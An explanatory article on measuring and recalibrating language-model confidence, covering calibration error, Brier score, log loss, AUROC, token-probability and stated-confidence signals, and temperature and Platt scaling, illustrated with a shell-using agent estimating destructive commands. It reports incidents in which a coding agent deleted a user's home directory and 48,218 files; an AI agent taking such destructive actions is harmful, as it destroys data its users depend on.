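# Recalibrating language-model confidence from token probabilities and from stated numbers

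## What calibration means and how it is measured

Recalibration is the correction of probability estimates with a function fitted to past outcomes. Weather forecasters saw the need for it long ago, and researchers now apply it to language models. Both the probability a model assigns to the words it writes and the confidence it states when asked, such as "90%", can serve as estimates of how likely it is to be right. Both are often too high. If the errors are regular, a correction learned from earlier cases can bring the estimates closer to the observed frequencies. The usual corrections are temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning. To tell whether a correction has helped, we need a definition of a good probability and a way to score it.

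A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose there are only two tokens, "Yes" with a logit of 2 and "No" with a logit of 0. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, "Yes" has a probability p of 7.39/8.39, or about 0.88, and "No" has a probability of 0.12. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, so adding 5 to both would not change them. With two tokens, the difference equals the log-odds of "Yes", log(p/(1−p)), which is 2 here.

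Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which yields a base model. Instruction tuning then trains it to follow requests, usually with examples of good responses followed by human judgments about which responses are better. The public mostly uses models that have been through both stages. Instruction tuning tends to damage the calibration of token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found this for all six models they tested in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), however, calibration was better after tuning in three of the eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models.

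### The definition, and a case to apply it to

A set of probability estimates is calibrated if, for every value p, the events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time. Of the cases given 80%, about 80% should turn out true. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition for a classifier as

P(the prediction is correct | the stated confidence is p) = p, for all p between 0 and 1.

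Calibration is a property of a set of estimates. Whether a single claim given 80% confidence turns out true or false is very little evidence about calibration.

The example from here on is an agent, a language model that acts through software tools. This agent has access to a computer's shell, the text interface for giving the machine commands. Before it runs a command, it must estimate the probability that the command will delete data someone needs. Willison (2025) recorded one such case, in which the coding agent Claude Code ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` on a user's Mac. Here `rm -rf` means "delete these folders and everything in them, without asking", and `~/` means the user's entire home directory.

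In September 2026 a developer reported that the same product had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*. The agent was rebuilding a test environment when it mistook Windows junctions, which are pointers to folders elsewhere on the disk, for ordinary folders and followed them into the live files, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. Anyone who knows the shell can see the danger in the text of the first accident's command, but the second command was dangerous because of how the disk was laid out. An agent that had not checked the layout would have had no good reason to give that command a higher risk estimate than a harmless one of the same form.

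If the agent's estimates are calibrated, one in twenty of the commands it puts at 5% would destroy something. The exact value matters once someone bases a rule on it. Suppose a user lets commands below 1% run unattended and wants to approve the rest. If the agent states 0.5% for commands that are destructive 5% of the time, those commands will run without approval and cause damage ten times as often as the user expects.

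Users cannot look up how far to trust such numbers, so they have to measure it themselves. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Scoring a set of estimates

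All the standard measures require each case's stated probability and its outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened (or the answer was right) and 0 if not.

To draw a reliability diagram, one sorts the cases into bins by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and plots the observed frequency of correct answers in each bin against the average confidence there. Calibrated estimates lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many cases each bin holds, so a large departure from the diagonal may reflect only a few cases.

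The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average distance between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by bin size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Suppose a model answers twenty questions. It gives ten answers a confidence of 0.9, and six of those are right. It gives the other ten 0.6, and five are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.3 in the first bin and by 0.1 in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20.

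The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. In the example, the six right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the four wrong ones 0.81 each, 3.30 in all. The answers at 0.6 contribute 5 × 0.16 + 5 × 0.36 = 2.60. Dividing 5.90 by 20 gives 0.295. (The score as Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, first defined it adds up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and comes out twice as large.)

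Brier wanted a score that gives a forecaster no reason to write down anything except an honest belief, and a line of algebra shows that this one qualifies. If an event has true probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1−p)² + (1−q)p² = (p−q)² + q(1−q).

The forecaster can't affect the second term, and the first is smallest when p = q. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper."

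Log loss is also proper. It is the average of −log(the probability given to what happened), with natural logarithms, and in the example it comes to 0.85. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose a command wipes a disk after the agent put the chance at 1%. The log loss for that case is 4.6. It would be 6.9 if the agent had put the chance at 0.1%, and infinite if it had put it at zero. The Brier scores for the first two estimates are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998. This difference matters for rare and damaging events, so I would not choose between two estimators of harm by the Brier score alone.

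The last measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on the order of the confidence numbers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The example has 11 right and 9 wrong answers, which form 99 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 30 pairs and ties in 49, so the AUROC is (30 + 24.5)/99 = 0.55. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1, so this model's confidence barely helps to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

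### Calibrated and useless

A forecaster who always gives the event's overall frequency is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens in exactly that share of cases. But these forecasts don't show which cases are more likely than others. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, give the example of a model that answers 0.5 for every image in a set that is half dogs and half cats. Brier gave a similar example with rain, which fell on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who always said 0.3 would have scored 0.42 on the original scale, where lower is better, while the actual forecasts, which varied from day to day, scored 0.19.

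Discrimination is the ability to tell cases apart, and a model can have it even when its confidence numbers are very inaccurate. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists, makes the same point about a closely related property, resolution. A system has resolution if it separates one type of outcome from another, even when the forecasts themselves are wrong.

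In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes 1,000 shell commands, 20 of which would delete something needed. One estimator assigns every command a 2% probability of being destructive. Another assigns 90% to 40 commands, including all 20 destructive ones, and 10% to the other 960. The table shows scores for both estimators, and for the second after a correction that replaces each of its two probabilities with the actual share of destructive commands among those that received it.

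| Estimator | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every command | 0 | 0.020 | 0.50 |
| 90% for 40 commands, 10% for 960 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.99 |
| The same, corrected to 50% and 0% | 0 | 0.010 | 0.99 |

The constant estimator scores better than the uncorrected one on both ECE and the Brier score. The uncorrected estimator is still more useful for choosing which commands a human should review, because it allows every disaster to be caught with 40 reviews. Its estimates are on the wrong scale, which recalibration can fix. Recalibration can't make the constant estimator distinguish between commands, because any function applied to 2% gives every command the same value.

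The Brier score contains both properties, and a decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973 separates them. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe its three parts: a reliability term that is zero under perfect calibration, a resolution term that rewards telling easy cases from hard ones, and a term that depends only on the base rate. For the twenty answers the sum is

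0.295 = 0.050 (reliability) − 0.0025 (resolution) + 0.2475 (base rate).

Correcting the confidence values can remove at most the 0.050, which would leave 0.245. That is hardly better than the 0.2475 from always giving a confidence of 0.55.

In practice, good calibration and good discrimination often go together. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to state their confidence on three question sets. GPT-5.2 had the highest AUROC (0.88) and the lowest ECE (0.08), while Qwen3-30B was worst on both (0.74 and 0.17). But a good AUROC doesn't guarantee calibration, because AUROC stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the confidence values, however badly it distorts them. A model can also achieve a low ECE just by learning the base rate, without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

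### Why ECE depends on the bins

Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. Using the same answers and stated confidences from GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dai and Wang obtained an ECE of 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.095 with fifteen and 0.102 with twenty, but 0.051 with ten bins that each held the same number of answers. The stated confidences cluster at a few round values, so moving a bin boundary past one of those values moves a large share of the answers into a different bin.

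Wide bins can make the expected calibration error (ECE) too low because overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel. Suppose an agent assigns a 1% probability of being destructive to 500 commands and a 9% probability to another 500, and 25 commands in each group are destructive. The true frequency is 5% in both groups, so every estimate is off by four percentage points. With ten equal-width bins, all 1,000 commands fall into the lowest bin, where the average confidence and the frequency are both 5%, so the ECE is zero. This is a serious problem for rare harms because nearly all the estimates of interest are below 10%.

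Kumar and colleagues prove that the calibration error measured with bins is never higher than the true error and may be only a tiny fraction of it. For an image classifier they had already recalibrated, they measured an error of about 0.02 with fifteen bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

Narrow bins make the estimate noisy. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 0.8 confidence, there is only a 30% chance that exactly eight are right. Otherwise the bin shows a gap that does not exist, and because ECE takes absolute values, these false gaps add up instead of cancelling. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports experiments in which this upward bias was worst for well-calibrated models and small samples. This matters for recalibration because a model just recalibrated on a modest budget meets both conditions.

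The number of bins therefore has to grow much more slowly than the number of cases. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) cites a recommendation that it grow with the cube root, so that eight times as many cases would justify twice as many bins. No choice of bins gives a definitive result, and Lin and colleagues warn that the choice can even change which of two methods looks better. An ECE is hard to interpret without its bin count and sample size. Reporting a Brier score or log loss beside it provides a check that doesn't depend on the bins.

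### Why fitting and testing need different data

Brier's 1950 paper already contains the idea of recalibration. Brier compared 85 rain forecasts with what happened and remarked that the forecaster "should modify or adjust his scale". It is hard to know whether the adjusted scale will also match outcomes for new forecasts.

The simplest recalibration map for the twenty answers replaces 0.9 with 0.6 and 0.6 with 0.5, the frequencies just observed. This reduces the ECE on those answers from 0.20 to zero. Because the map copies the observed frequencies, the ECE would be zero whatever the outcomes, so this result is no evidence that the map works. Ten answers give only a rough estimate of accuracy. A model that is right 75% of the time when its stated confidence is 0.9 will still get six or fewer out of ten right in 22% of samples, and the corrected value will then be 0.6 or lower, which is at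 least 0.15 too low.

The map needs a calibration set, a collection of cases with known outcomes kept apart from the test data. It should also be separate from the model's training data. Guo and colleagues describe how a neural network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more confident, so its behaviour on those examples is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues split 50,000 images into 20,000 to fit the map, 5,000 to choose the bin boundaries and 25,000 to measure the remaining error.

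Fitting the map on separate data protects only against overfitting. The methods that Guo and colleagues tested also assume that the calibration cases and later cases come from the same distribution. For the agent with the shell, that would mean the logged commands resemble the ones it will run next, on disks laid out in much the same way. A map fitted to logs from a company's disposable test servers, where hardly any file matters, would give probabilities of harm far too low for somebody's laptop.

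## What token probabilities and stated numbers each measure

A recalibration map takes a raw score as input, either a token probability or a stated confidence. Both may carry information about the probability that the answer is right, but neither is that probability.

### Scores computed from token probabilities

The simplest case is a multiple-choice question that the model answers with one letter, whose probability can serve as the confidence. Some probability usually goes to tokens that aren't option letters, such as a space or the first word of an explanation. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) therefore distinguishes the letter's raw probability from one renormalized over the options:

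renormalized p(B) = p(B) / (p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D))

Suppose "B" has a probability of 0.54, the other three letters share 0.06, and the remaining 0.40 goes to words such as "The". The raw score for "B" is 0.54, and the renormalized score is 0.54/0.60, or 0.90. Only the renormalized score compares "B" with the other letters alone, because the raw score also falls when the model is more likely to begin with a sentence. Both scores use the first token of the reply, so if the model reasons step by step before answering, they may not match the probability of the letter on the final line.

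A free-text answer has several tokens. The probability of the whole string is the product of the token probabilities, each computed given everything before it. This product shrinks with every added token, so it favours short answers. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, studied two averages that reduce this bias:

length-normalized joint probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

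mean probability = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

For a two-token answer with probabilities 0.5 and 0.98, the product is 0.49, the length-normalized product is 0.70 and the mean is 0.74. If the answer has one token at 0.5 and nine at 0.98, the length-normalized product rises to 0.92 and the mean to 0.93. The doubtful token now has little effect on either score, even though it might be the one digit of a date that determines whether the answer is right.

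Either average can cover only the final answer or the whole response, including the reasoning. The choice matters because the probability of an answer token depends on the text before it. Once a model has written "12 × 4 = 46, so the total is", the token "46" is very likely even though it is wrong. Ma and colleagues point out that low-probability tokens earlier in the reasoning may be a better sign of an error.

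A related score uses entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when the candidates share it equally. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) computes the entropy over the 20 most likely tokens at each position, averages it over the response, divides by the maximum possible value and subtracts the result from one.

P(True) works differently. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, first let the model answer a question. A second prompt then showed the question with the proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The score is

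P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False")).

Their prompt labelled the two options (A) and (B), so they compared the probabilities of the labels. P(True) is still a token probability, but the token is now a verdict on the answer. Their models were mostly base models with up to 52 billion parameters. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically near 50%. With examples of the task, it became reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question also helped, especially on short-answer tasks.

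P(True) requires a second pass over the question and the response, which takes a lot of compute when the reasoning is long. Ma and colleagues instead appended the true-or-false question directly to the original response. This reduced the number of extra tokens processed by 88%, with calibration comparable to that of the separate prompt.

### Why the probability of a wording is something else

Kadavath and colleagues give "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" as two ways to name the same man. Even a model that puts all its probability on him as the first president must divide it between these phrases, and the longer one will get a small share. If the model writes the longer phrase, the token probability will be low even though the answer is right. Token probability therefore depends both on what the model has learned about presidents and on how people usually refer to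 them.

In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) showed that rewording an answer can change whether a model ranks it above another. They asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America. It gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gave "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada".

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) formally defines the amount of probability lost in this way. For each option, the loss is the total probability of all its synonyms minus the probability of the listed wording, and these differences are summed across options. According to the paper, the loss does not affect accuracy when all strings outside the list together have less probability than the gap between the top two options, because reassigning that probability cannot change which option ranks first.

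The confidence can still be wrong when the top option's lead is larger than the total probability of strings outside the list. Suppose the top option has 0.52, the second 0.22, the others together 0.06, and strings outside the list 0.20. The top option would stay first even if all the outside strings meant the same as the second, because its lead is 0.30. But the probability of what the top option means could be anything from 0.52 to 0.72, depending on how much of the 0.20 belongs to synonyms for it.

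Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing the probability of an answer given the question by its probability after a short generic prompt, such as "the answer is:". An unusual phrase has a low probability in both places, so the division largely cancels the effect of its rarity. For the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered accuracy on the easier ARC questions from 73.5% to 63.3%. The ratio can exceed one, so it helps to choose an answer but isn't a confidence. Kadavath and colleagues instead listed the options in the prompt and had the model reply with a letter, so each option had only one wording.

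Recalibration that uses only an answer's token probability can't separate uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about the answer, because it assigns the same confidence to equal probabilities. An answer may have a probability of 0.3 because the model splits its probability among three names for the same city or among three different cities.

An agent with shell access can delete a folder with `rm -rf build` or `rm -r -f ./build`. The two commands do the same thing, but a model is likely to write the first far more often. The probability of either string measures how likely the agent is to write it, not whether the folder holds files that someone needs. To get a token probability that bears on that, one would have to ask a P(True) question such as "This command will delete data someone needs. True or false?"

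### Ways of asking for a number

A stated number is also about the answer itself, and anyone who can read the model's text can collect it. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) includes most of the usual formats. In the one-stage format, the model gives its answer and a probability in the same reply. In the two-stage format, it answers first, then gives the probability when prompted in a second turn. Either format can request several guesses with a probability for each, and the guess with the highest probability counts as the answer.

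The model can also express its confidence as a phrase, from "Almost certain" down to "Almost no chance". Tian and colleagues converted these phrases to numbers in two ways. One used a survey of what 123 people took such phrases to mean. The other used the model's accuracy on held-out questions when it chose each phrase, which is already a simple recalibration map. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a prompt that gives a probability range for each of ten phrases, such as 0.6 to 0.7 for "Likely", so no conversion is needed.

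The prompt format can greatly affect calibration. When GPT-3.5-turbo answered science exam questions and stated its probabilities in the same turn, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.234 with one guess, 0.132 with two and 0.065 with four. When it made one guess and gave the probability in a second turn, its ECE was 0.340. Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology, where considering alternatives makes people less overconfident. GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, and these differences may not carry over to current ones.

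Text unrelated to the question can also change the stated number. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed praise, criticism or nonsense, such as "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy," before the task. All three raised the stated confidence and weakened its relation to the token probabilities. Instructing the model to reflect the probabilities in its final layer did not significantly strengthen that relation. Asking for a number left accuracy unchanged and had little effect on the token probabilities, so an experimenter can collect both signals in one run.

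### Which numbers the models choose

Dai and Wang tested whether the scale affects the answers. Their six models answered 1,000 questions from MMLU, 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 817 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. They prompted each model for an answer and a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). They set the sampling temperature to zero, so each model produced its most likely token at every step.

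All six models used little of the 0–100 scale. Each model's three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. The last column of the table gives each model's M-ratio, first on the 0–100 scale and then on a 0–20 scale. The M-ratio measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Commonest value (share of replies) | Accuracy at that value | Share of top three values | Distinct values | M-ratio, 0–100 → 0–20 |
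|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85% | 85.3% | 21 | 0.92 → 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 79% | 78.2% | 28 | 0.82 → 0.89 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 83% | 88.6% | 19 | 0.78 → 0.84 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 76% | 81.5% | 24 | 0.76 → 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 79% | 92.1% | 17 | 0.74 → 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 71% | 90.3% | 15 | 0.62 → 0.68 |

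Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100% confidence on more than two thirds of the questions and was wrong on about a fifth of those, so easy questions don't explain the clustering. No recalibration map could separate these wrong answers from the right ones, because it would adjust every 100% to the same value.

Dai and Wang suggest that the models favour round numbers because such numbers are common in their training text. In the two open models whose token probabilities they examined, multiples of five accounted for 92.4% and 94.1% of the probability among the five most likely tokens. The models that gave round numbers more probability in a given condition also wrote them more often, but this is weak evidence that training text is the cause, since a model's token probabilities determine what it writes.

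The experiments with unusual ranges are more informative. When the scale ran from 3 to 38, where fewer than a fifth of the whole numbers are multiples of five, 58.3% of GPT-5.2's replies were still multiples of five. Another 8.6% of its replies fell clearly outside the range, as did 21.2% of Qwen3-30B's. When the scale started at 60, the models' replies stayed near the top rather than spreading out over the remaining numbers, and the M-ratio fell for all six models, from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2.

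The 0–20 scale was the best of the five ordinary scales, which ended at 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. It has 21 values, as many as there are multiples of five from 0 to 100, so the models lost little of the detail they had been using.

To compute the M-ratio, one first counts an answer as high-confidence if its rescaled confidence exceeds a threshold. Let H be the share of right answers with high confidence and F the share of wrong ones. Then

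meta-d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. If H is 80% and F is 20%, meta-d′ is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. If the shares are equal, it is zero. The M-ratio divides meta-d′ by d′, a matching measure of performance on the task itself, so that harder and easier tasks can be compared. A value of 1 would mean that the confidence captures all the information available from the task.

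The M-ratio rose by 0.03 to 0.07 in the six models and by 0.08 in a seventh, Llama-3-8B. All the gains were statistically significant. In GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, the two models tested again with random sampling, the gain was the same at every sampling temperature. One weakness of the measure is that its thresholds, 0.9 and 0.95, are the same values at which replies cluster on the 0–100 scale, so a small shift in a common reply could move many answers across a threshold.

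ECE also improved by 0.02 to 0.04, but much of that may come from how the answers were binned. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, moving to a 0–20 scale cut ECE by 0.028 with ten bins of equal width, but by only 0.003 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. For Llama 4 Maverick, the drops were 0.033 and 0.003. The 0–20 scale takes no extra work to adopt and probably helps a little with ranking, but the evidence that it improves calibration is weaker.

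### Averaging over the digit tokens

When a model writes "0.9", it may also have given "0.8" and "0.5" a fair amount of probability, which can't be seen from the written number. If the logits are available, one can average the candidate numbers, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the one the model wrote.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, did this for numbers with one decimal place. They took the probabilities of "0" and "1" before the decimal point and of the ten digits after it, and renormalized each set to sum to one. The resulting confidence is

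c = p("1") × 1.0 + p("0") × (Σ d × q(d)) / 10,

where q(d) is the probability of the digit d after "0.". Suppose "1" has a probability of 0.05 and "0" has 0.95, and the digits 9, 8 and 5 have 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The average digit is 8.4, and c = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.84 = 0.848. The model would most often write 0.9.

Averaging also removes noise. If a model samples its number from a distribution with mean m and variance v, the expected squared error against an outcome t is

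(m − t)² + v.

Reporting the mean avoids the second term. In the example, v is about 0.015, so sampling the number instead would add that much to the expected Brier score.

When Fan and colleagues tried the average on Qwen3-8B, the AUROC rose from 0.644 to 0.765 on mathematics and from 0.690 to 0.782 on code, with no retraining. The ECE on mathematics fell only from 0.472 to 0.442. Because the average improved the ranking, it is a better input for a recalibration map than the written number, though most of the overconfidence remained.

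They also tested versions of the model that had been explicitly rewarded for calibrated numbers during training. These versions still wrote only between 10 and 22 distinct values, so the clustering also occurs in models trained for the task. Averaging improved their AUROC too, though by less.

For a percentage scale, *ConfTuner* (2025) treats each whole number from 0 to 100 as one token and applies the softmax function only to those 101 tokens' logits. This keeps tokens that are not numbers out of the calculation. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) instead averaged over the five most likely tokens of any kind, and the calculation failed when some of them were not numbers.

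All these versions need the logits, or at least the probabilities of the most likely tokens, at the position where the number appears. They can't be used with an API that returns only text, but averaging the numbers from repeated samples can approximate the result.

### How closely the two signals agree

If a model's stated confidence came directly from its token probabilities, the two would rise and fall together. Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight classification tasks with 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The token score was the renormalized probability of the chosen option, and the models stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10.

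A setting is one combination of task, model and prompt. When each signal was averaged over all the questions in a setting, the correlation between the two averages was 0.48 across all settings, 0.26 for base models alone and −0.005 for instruction-tuned models alone. The overall correlation is higher than in either group because instruction-tuned models had higher averages on both signals, and this difference between the groups adds to the correlation.

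The near-zero correlation means that, among instruction-tuned models, a setting's average token probability doesn't help predict its average stated confidence. The estimate is imprecise, since the reported p-values imply only a little over 100 settings. Even if these were independent, a true correlation of nearly 0.2 in either direction would fit the data. Many of them share a model or a task, so the real uncertainty is larger.

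Averages over a setting can't show whether token probability and stated confidence rise and fall together from one question to the next. Suppose that in each of two models, stated confidence rises whenever token probability does, so the two rank the questions identically. The first model could still average 0.94 on token probability and 0.80 on stated confidence, while the second averages 0.96 and 0.70. The second model would then have the higher average token probability but the lower average stated confidence.

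The data from Zhang and colleagues contain a milder case of this. When they computed the correlation question by question within each setting, it averaged 0.135. In a paired comparison, it was 0.172 for instruction-tuned models and 0.118 for base models, the reverse of the order found with the averages. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Across individual answers, the correlation is weak but above zero in both groups.

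Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak correlation partly to a lack of variation. Instruction-tuned models often give nearly all their answers a token probability close to 1 and a stated confidence near the top of the scale, which limits how strongly the two can correlate. A low correlation also doesn't show which signal is closer to the truth. Each might help to predict errors that the other misses.

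*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) also finds a weak relation between token probabilities and stated confidence for individual answers. An answer's token probabilities explained 4.9% of the variance in the confidence the model stated for it, a correlation of 0.23. Random variation in the stated number probably doesn't account for all of the remaining variance, because the ratings correlated at 0.63 when the model rated the same answers twice. Much of what determines the stated number is therefore stable between runs but not reflected in the answer's token probabilities.

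*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examined models' activations, the long lists of numbers they compute while processing text. One direction in the space of activations tracked whether the answer was correct, and another tracked the model's stated confidence. The cosine of the angle between them was below 0.04, so they were nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in such a large space would be too, so the result is consistent with two largely separate signals. The first direction is not a token probability, but its existence suggests that a model's activations can contain usable information about its accuracy that its stated number leaves out.

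## Four ways to correct a confidence score

All four standard recalibration methods use past confidence scores and their outcomes. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling adjust the whole scale using a formula with one or two free parameters. Histogram binning and isotonic regression group the past cases and replace each score with the accuracy of its group.

Ten answers are enough to show how the results differ.

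| Confidence | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

The average confidence is 0.81, but only six of the ten answers are right, so the model is overconfident by 0.21. Ten cases are too few to fit a map for deployment, but they let a reader check the arithmetic by hand.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling as the simplest form of Platt scaling. Physicists and machine-learning researchers already used temperatures for other purposes, but the paper's authors knew of no earlier use in calibration. The method divides every logit by the same positive number T, the calibration temperature, before applying the softmax function:

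q(k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. In the earlier example with a logit of 2 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", setting T to 2 lowers the probability of "Yes" from 0.88 to 0.73. The order of the logits never changes, so the model's preferred answer and its accuracy stay the same.

T is the only free parameter, and it is usually chosen to minimise the log loss of the correct options in the calibration set. This is a convex problem in one dimension, and Guo and colleagues report that a standard optimiser solves it in ten iterations, which take a fraction of a second.

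If someone saved only the probabilities, raising each to the power 1/T and renormalizing gives the same result as dividing the logits by T. Rounding can spoil this, as Khan and Misri (2026) found in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*. Their model, Laya, gives a probability to each option that the caller lists, and their logs kept four decimals. For questions with twelve options, nearly every record contained at least one zero, which has no logarithm. Replacing the zeros with 0.000000001 gave a T of 4.20, while using 0.00005 gave 2.25.

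Often there is only one score per answer, such as a stated confidence of 90%. Temperature scaling then acts on its log-odds:

q = sigmoid(log-odds(p) / T), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The sigmoid function turns log-odds back into a probability. With two options, the one-score form is identical to the full-vector form, because the log-odds equal the difference between the two logits. With more options they differ, because the full-vector form also uses the probabilities of the rejected options. If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.60 and T is 2, the one-score form always gives 0.55. The full-vector form gives 0.55 if one other option has the remaining 0.40, but 0.41 if the 0.40 is split equally among three others. As T grows, the one-score form approaches 1/2, and the full-vector form approaches one divided by the number of options.

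Fitting the full vector requires a record of which option was correct, while the one-score form needs only a record of whether the model's answer was right.

For the ten answers, the one-score form has its lowest log loss at a T of about 2.3. This lowers 0.95 to 0.78 and 0.60 to 0.54. The average corrected confidence is 0.67, still above the accuracy of 0.60. The reason lies in the condition that holds at the best T:

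Σ log-odds(p_i) × (outcome_i − q_i) = 0

This sum gives the most weight to answers with high confidence. The unweighted errors need not cancel, so the average can still be wrong. Changing T also cannot move a score from above 0.5 to below it, even though only one of the three answers scored at 0.60 or 0.70 was right.

Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beyond sigmoids*, describe an error that can be corrected exactly by dividing the log-odds. Suppose some evidence supports an answer with a probability of 0.70, and a classifier counts that evidence twice, as if it came from two independent sources. The log-odds double from 0.85 to 1.69, and the probability becomes 0.84. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature T of 2 restores 0.70. Temperature scaling of a single score assumes that all log-odds are too large, or too small, by the same factor, and that a score of 0.5 is already correct.

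Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, instead chose the T that gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on the calibration set. On the ten answers, with ten bins of equal width, this would give a T of about 7.3. All the corrected values would then lie between 0.51 and 0.60, inside a single bin, where their average of 0.56 is close to the accuracy. The ECE would be 0.04, compared with 0.12 at a T of 2.3, but the log loss would be worse, at 0.65 instead of 0.62. Fitting to the ECE can favor a map whose errors cancel out within a bin, so log loss is the safer target.

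### Platt scaling

Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, wanted probabilities from support vector machines, classifiers whose raw outputs can be any real number. The solution was to train the classifier first and then fit a sigmoid to its outputs:

q = sigmoid(a × s + b)

The two free parameters are the slope a and the intercept b. The score s need not be a probability. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the average logit of the tokens a language model had written as the score, with outcomes such as whether a program passed its tests.

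When the raw score is a probability, the effect of Platt scaling depends on whether s is the probability itself or its log-odds. With log-odds, a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 leave every score unchanged, and a slope of 1/T with an intercept of 0 is temperature scaling. No slope and intercept reproduce the original scores when s is the probability itself, and Kull and colleagues show that Platt scaling can then make a well-calibrated classifier worse. Their alternative, beta calibration, gives log(p) and −log(1−p) separate slopes and becomes Platt scaling on the log-odds when those slopes are equal. From here on, s is the log-odds of the confidence.

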